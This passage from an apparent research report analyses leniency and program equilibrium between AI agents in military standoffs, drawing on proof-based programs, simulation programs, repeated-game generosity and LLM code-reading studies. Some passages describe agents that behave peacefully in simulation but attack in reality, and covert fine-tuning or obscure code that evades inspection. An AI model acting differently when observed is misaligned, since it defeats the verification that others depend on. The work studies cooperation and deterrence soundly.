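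To prove this, suppose the two programs are in equilibrium but B's action isn't its best reply to A's action. B could then swap in an identical-looking program that does take the best reply. A would act as before, so B would gain, which means the original programs weren't in equilibrium. With perfect transparency B can't make this swap, because no two programs look the same.

Fine-tuning could probably change a large neural network's decision in one particular standoff without leaving a trace that A could find in ten minutes. B could then deviate undetectably, or nearly so, even if A's own code were perfectly clear.

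The proof deals with each side separately, so it also covers the case in which only B can change unseen. In any stable outcome without randomising, B then makes its best reply to A's action. In the temptation game, B always defects, so A's openness doesn't help. In the fear game, B's best reply to restraint is restraint, so B has no reason to attack if it can see that A will hold back, even though A can't see into B.

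This is a good argument for leniency in the fear game, because one readable, restrained fleet can be enough for peace. But it requires B to be certain of A's restraint, and CUPOD's restraint is hard to verify.

### Leniency built another way

CUPOD has two separate faults. It acts on a proof of its opponent's defection before asking whether there is a proof of cooperation, and its own cooperation rests on an empty search. A different lenient program can fix the first fault completely:

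```
LENIENT(k), facing program X:
    if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will cooperate: cooperate
    if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will defect: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

LENIENT is the WAIT program with a fixed budget and "cooperate" in its last line. None of these papers analyses it, but the bounded Löb theorem determines what two copies do. If there is a proof within the budget that LENIENT cooperates with its copy, the first search finds it and LENIENT cooperates. This satisfies the theorem's condition, so with a large enough budget the proof exists and both copies cooperate. If the budget is too small to prove anything, they cooperate by default.

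The argument showing that two CUPODs fight doesn't work here. A proof that the copy will strike leads to a strike only if the first search has failed, and the program can't easily prove that the search failed.

The method Critch and colleagues use for pairs of different programs also shows that LENIENT and DUPOC cooperate when both have large budgets, whereas DUPOC attacks CUPOD. LENIENT still attacks an opponent that it can prove will attack, and never attacks one that was going to hold back. Nobody has checked these claims in Lean, but each follows in a few lines from theorems proved by Critch and colleagues or Duclaux and colleagues. The war between two CUPODs is therefore specific to that lenient program and doesn't count against leniency in general.

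The second fault remains. If B's decision runs through a neural network, LENIENT finds no proof either way and cooperates by default, but a strict B of similar ability may be unable to verify that LENIENT will cooperate. A can avoid this problem if its restraint doesn't depend on any search. If a fleet holds fire until it has been hit, whatever it predicts, verifying its restraint takes only a short proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC, given a large enough budget, cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Holding fire until hit suits a fear game in which the fleet would survive a first strike, but it invites a first strike in the temptation game.

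Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the program which sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise copies its opponent's move in a simulation also cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC can prove that this program will cooperate because the program's cooperation never depends on a failed proof search.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real AI agents. Critch and colleagues say their theorems apply only to agents that can represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much effort they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. They also show that two strict agents that act on a proof with only 90% probability still cooperate at least 80% of the time, so the effect doesn't require programs that follow their rule every time.

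Current language models can reason about proofs, but they don't choose actions by searching for a proof up to a fixed length. The models in the nuclear benchmark also often gave different answers to the same prompt. *Math for AI safety* calls the result for two strict programs a proof of concept. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their toy programs with large neural networks.

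The self-fulfilling expectation of attack may carry over more easily than the theorems. An agent that strikes when it is confident of being attacked, and knows that its opponent does the same, can reason its way into a war without any formal logic. Designers can guard against this by having the agent look for a consistent peaceful outcome before it looks for a reason to strike. This won't protect it from an attacker whose code it can't read, because LENIENT, like CUPOD, doesn't strike that opponent.

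## How much leniency can be given before attack pays

LENIENT doesn't attack any opponent whose code it can't read, and an opponent that knows this may decide to attack. B's designers can work out what a peaceful program and an attacking program would each earn against A. In the temptation game, the attacking program earns more if A is lenient enough.

The 75% threshold for striking was calculated with B's behaviour fixed. In this section, B chooses its program knowing how well A reads programs. The agents and error rates below are invented, and the calculations are this report's own except where a source is named.

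### When B prefers peace

Two rates describe how A treats B. The hit rate, d, is the probability that A strikes when B is going to attack. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that A strikes when B was going to hold back. On average, B gets:

```
hold back:   (1 − f)R + fS   =   R − f(R − S)
attack:      (1 − d)T + dP   =   T − d(T − P)
```

Holding back is at least as good for B when

```
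d(T − P) − f(R − S) ≥ T − R
```

The right-hand side is what B gains by attacking an agent that holds back. On the left, T − P is what B loses if A catches the attack, and R − S is what B loses if A strikes a peaceful B, so false alarms weaken deterrence.

In the temptation game, T − P = R − S = 3 and T − R = 1, so d − f must be at least 1/3. The table compares three agents.

| Agent A | d | f | B's payoff from holding back | B's payoff from attacking | Two such agents both hold back |
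|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 36% |
| lenient | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 90% |
| over-lenient | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 98% |

The strict agent and the lenient agent deter B equally well, since d − f is 0.55 for both and attacking leaves B 0.65 points worse off either way. But when neither agent means harm, two strict agents both hold back only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), while two lenient agents do so 90% of the time. The strict agents earn 1.2 points each on average, and the lenient agents earn 1.9.

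These percentages assume that the two agents make their mistakes independently. If they always raised false alarms together, for example because they run the same model, two strict agents would both hold back 60% of the time and two lenient agents 95%.

The over-lenient agent almost never starts a fight by mistake, but it catches too few attacks to deter B, which gains 0.13 points by attacking. The 98% in the last column therefore applies only if B doesn't attack.

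Some opponents may attack whatever A does. Against them, the lenient agent loses 0.40 points on average and the strict agent 0.05. A group of lenient agents would still do better than a group of strict ones unless more than two-thirds of their opponents were attackers of this kind.

The lenient agent's hit rate of 60% has to hold for the attack B would choose. If A catches 60% of attackers on average but only 10% of those with a certain kind of obscure code, B's designers will write that kind of code. CUPOD is an extreme case, because its hit rate against DUPOC is zero.

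The ability to retaliate makes up for a low hit rate. If A's retaliation would take 5 points from B, an agent that never strikes first needs a 20% chance of being able to retaliate in order to deter an attack, but the over-lenient agent needs only a 4% chance.

### Blank inspections

The default matters only when A learns nothing from an inspection. Suppose A correctly identifies B's intent in a share r of inspections and learns nothing in the rest, and that a blank result is equally likely whether or not B means to attack. After a blank result, A holds back with probability g, which is 1 for a lenient default and 0 for a strict one.

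```
d = r + (1 − r)(1 − g)
f =     (1 − r)(1 − g)
d − f = r
```

The difference between d and f doesn't depend on g, so in the temptation game A's default has no effect on whether B attacks. B prefers peace if A can read at least a third of the programs it inspects, and prefers to attack otherwise. The default does affect how often peaceful agents fight. If each can read half the programs it meets, two agents with lenient defaults always hold back from each other, while two with strict defaults both hold back only 25% of the time.

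This exact tie depends on the payoffs. With the most common prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a lenient default deters B only if A can read at least half the programs, while a strict default deters B if A can read at least a third. A strict default lowers the share A must be able to read whenever T − P is larger than R − S.

In the fear game, by contrast, leniency makes peace more attractive to B, because a false alarm hurts B much more than a failed attack does. Suppose a side caught unprepared loses 1,000 points. B then prefers peace under a lenient default however few programs A can read, but under a strict default only if A can read at least 92% of them. The strict agent in the table would provoke a peaceful B into attacking even without blank inspections, since B would lose an average of 400 points to false alarms if it stayed peaceful and only 79 if it attacked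 first. Against the lenient agent, B would lose 50 points by staying peaceful and 72 by attacking.

The calculation no longer holds when B can choose to be unreadable. If attackers always make their code unreadable and peaceful agents never do, a lenient default detects no attackers, while a strict one detects all of them with no false alarms. This is the argument for rewarding readable code, and it assumes that peaceful agents can write it.

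### Holding back by chance

The leniency of Oesterheld's simulation program is the probability ε that it holds back without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the result. This leniency keeps the simulations from nesting forever, but it also gives every attacker a chance of success.

A program that always attacks gets T with probability ε, when the simulation program holds back outright. Otherwise the simulation reveals the attack, and both sides defect. A program that always holds back gets R. Attacking therefore doesn't pay as long as

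```
εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R,   or   ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)
```

Here d is 1 − ε and f is zero. The limit on ε is 1/2 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 2/3 in the temptation game, where a program can therefore hold back outright more than half the time without making a constant attack worthwhile. If both players submit the program with a small enough ε, neither gains by changing it, and Oesterheld shows that both cooperate.

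The same limit applies to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and so lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A player that always defects against it earns T in the first round and P in every later one, while a player that always cooperates earns R in every round. Comparing the two expected totals gives the same inequality.

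Oesterheld uses this similarity to turn strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game. He proves that the programs keep properties of the strategies and that opponents respond to both in the same way. Cooper and colleagues describe each simulation as an imaginary earlier round. When the program holds back without simulating anything, it is in the first round. Otherwise it sees what its opponent did in the previous round.

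Two copies of Oesterheld's program can respond only to the previous round. Cooper and colleagues designed a version for programs that share a source of random numbers. It can look back over the whole imaginary history, so it could use more patient rules, such as striking only after two defections in a row.

In practice, a simulation may not match what the other side does. The table shows how two copies of Oesterheld's program do in the temptation game if each simulation in the chain gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

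| ε | Average depth of the simulations | How often each copy holds back | Payoff of each copy | Payoff of a program that always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 67% | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 19 | 86% | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 99.6% | 1.99 | 2.11 |

Each program copies the one below it, so an error anywhere in the chain passes all the way up. A program with ε at 1% runs a long chain of simulations and often ends up attacking its own copy. With ε at 50%, it runs one simulation on average and almost always reaches peace. Attacking it is still a bad choice at 50%, but pays at 70%.

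More leniency therefore saves computing time as well as avoiding mistaken attacks. Small probabilities of leniency may seem natural for a cautious agent, but they are the worst choice here unless opponents attack regardless of what they expect to gain. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses whether his programs are inefficient and how to stop them from cooperating with unconditional cooperators.

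### Generosity in repeated games

Most game theory research on forgiving mistakes uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times. Tit-for-tat won the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it handles errors badly. If both players use it and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern.

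If two tit-for-tat players make errors, however rarely, in the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), they earn the same average as two players who choose at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2.25 a round, compared with 3 without errors.

The remedy is to let some defections pass. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and also cooperates with probability g after its opponent defects. Molander calculated in 1985 how large g can be before stingier strategies start to benefit, and Nowak and Sigmund gave the strategy its name. The limit is the smaller of two numbers:

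```
1 − (T − R)/(R − S)
(R − P)/(T − P)
```

Each number guards against a different kind of exploitation. A player that defects once gains T − R in that round, but in the next round its generous opponent punishes it with probability 1 − g, and if punished it loses R − S. The first number is the value of g at which the gain equals the expected loss. The second is the value at which defecting in every round earns as much as cooperating, and it equals the limit on ε.

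With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits on forgiveness are 1/3 and 1/2. The smaller one applies, so a generous player should forgive one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25%, which doesn't match its own formula.) If each player's move goes wrong 1% of the time, two players that forgive a third of defections each earn about 2.97 a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. In the temptation game, both limits are 2/3.

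Oesterheld's program also has to stay within both limits, because an opponent can attack at random. If ε is 40% and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always attacks earns 2.6, less than the 3 it would get from peace. But a program that attacks one time in six earns about 3.02, because the simulation usually shows it not attacking. Although this gain is tiny, it means the safe limit for ε is 1/3.

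In the fear game, both formulas give numbers above 1, so no amount of generosity makes attacking worthwhile. This is because attacking a side that holds back leaves the attacker worse off than peace would.

Tournaments with errors support some generosity. In one that Donninger ran, each move had a 10% chance of being altered, and tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, did better. So did two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how its opponent responds to its moves and that had done poorly in Axelrod's original tournaments.

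Wu and Axelrod (1995) added errors to a tournament made up of earlier entries. Generous tit-for-tat was very effective when the other strategies had not adapted to errors, but a contrite version of tit-for-tat did better against strategies that had. The contrite version does not retaliate when punished for its own accidental defections, so it restores cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it.

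Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran experiments with people in which a computer sometimes changed the move a player had chosen. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they didn't retaliate after a single defection. Many also tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player. Waiting for a second defection resembles requiring two alarms before a strike.

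Generosity works only when errors are fairly rare. As the chance of an error approaches one in two, every strategy's moves become nearly random, and the best response to a random opponent is to defect. Kollock found in a simulation that stinginess does better than forgiveness when errors are common, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a criticism that its strategies weren't representative.

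### One standoff with no next round

The fleets off the disputed coast may meet only once, which would remove most of the protection a generous player has in a repeated game. A player that forgives a third of defections is safe because it punishes the other two-thirds in the next round. If B destroys A's fleet, there is no next round, so A's protection depends on detecting the attack beforehand or having enough drones left to retaliate.

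A single standoff also leaves no time to recover from a mistake. In a repeated game, two generous players earn nearly the full reward because a mistake spoils only a few rounds out of hundreds. In the fear game, the two sides lose 160 points if one mistakenly strikes a peaceful fleet, and they have no later rounds to earn them back.

An agent in a single standoff can't learn from its opponent's record, as the Downing strategy does, or atone for an accident. A contrite player has to accept the next punishment without retaliating, which is little help to a fleet that has attacked by mistake and may not survive the counterattack.

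Simulation restores part of what is missing, because the imaginary earlier round lets A punish B for what B was about to do. This works only if B behaves the same in simulation as in the real standoff. In the program by Cooper and colleagues, a simulated copy can't tell whether more rounds will follow, just as players in a repeated game don't know which round is last. But a real B might notice that its sensors show no sea, or that its commands move no drones. If B holds back in every simulation and attacks in reality, the hit rate is zero and A's generosity makes no difference.

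Only the limit on leniency carries over from the repeated-game results, and here A responds to a reading of B's program instead of B's last move. Players in a repeated game can also see whether their generosity is being abused and reduce it, but A's designers have to choose g before the only standoff in which it matters, without having seen B attack or hold back.

### Language models that read each other's programs

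Whether A can reach d − f of 1/3 depends on how well it reads programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this ability on 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code.

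If mistakes fell equally on cooperators and defectors, an agent would need to be right two times in three to deter attacks in the temptation game. The model Mistral Small was right about the undisguised code only 40% of the time when asked for an immediate answer, but 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step. An agent with too little time to reason could therefore become easy to exploit. Models also made significantly more mistakes about programs that use random numbers, such as Oesterheld's.

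These accuracy figures combine hits and false alarms, so they don't give d and f. The people who wrote the strategies also weren't trying to fool a language model, as B's designers might be. Predicting whether a program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator is also easier than predicting what it would do to A, because A's decision depends on the prediction.

In the same study, copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs and could read its opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing the next. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, defending themselves if necessary, and a third group was allowed to mislead opponents.

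*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* finds that every type of agent scored best against the cooperative agents, and concludes that the others exploited them moderately. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents weren't unconditionally generous, since their programs contained defensive countermeasures more often than anything else and sometimes copied useful parts of their opponents' code.

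The researchers also simulated populations in which agents with higher scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can make the other player lose points by taking certain coins, agents that only maximised their own score took over the whole population. These results support conditional cooperation in some games, but the prisoner's dilemma matches lasted ten rounds and the agents rewrote their programs between matches. An agent that was exploited once could therefore respond, which A may never have a chance to do.

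In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied a situation in which the weaker side can't respond. One player has some money and either shares it equally or keeps it all. A language model makes that choice after reading both players' written strategies, and then the players swap roles. Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide how each would treat the others.

The strategy that always shares came eighth, ahead only of the one that never shares. It lost everything to the purely selfish strategy and to three kinds of conditional cooperator. One of the three shares only with players that reciprocate, another shares only with players whose decisions depend on whom they face, and the third punishes anybody who is too generous to exploiters.

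Three other strategies shared with everyone except the selfish player, which is close to what a lenient agent with good information would do. They came first, fifth and sixth. All three made the same choices, so their ranks differed because of how others treated them. The strategy that punishes excessive generosity shared with the winner and took from the other two. The model was apparently responding to how the strategies were worded as well as to what they did. Glass notes that aggressive rules for judging others sometimes misfire against cooperative opponents.

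Being misread can hurt a player badly in this game because, with 60 units to divide, receiving a share is worth about five times what the player gives up by sharing. Suppose some players are protectors, who treat each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. Using the same ratio, Glass finds that exploiting generous players is then worthwhile only if there are more than about five unconditional sharers for each protector. A few agents that punish aggression against others could therefore make leniency safer, though punishment after a surprise attack can't restore the victim's fleet.

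The weakest evidence that models can sustain leniency comes from how they react to meaningless information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single prisoner's dilemma. The models almost always defected when they knew nothing about the other player, except for GPT-4o, which chose more or less at random. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%.

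Six models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting at higher levels. The models mostly justified cooperating as the best way to increase their own payoff, since a similar player would probably make the same choice.

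Kundu and colleagues modeled this reasoning with a player who, when switching from cooperating to defecting, expects the other player to switch too with probability b. Cooperation then holds if b is at least (T − R)/(T − P). A must be able to read at least this same share of programs for a lenient default to deter B. In the temptation game, the threshold is 1/3.

But a similarity score deters attacks only if it depends on what the other side will do. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score treats attackers and peaceful opponents alike, so d equals f, and attacking it always pays in the temptation game.
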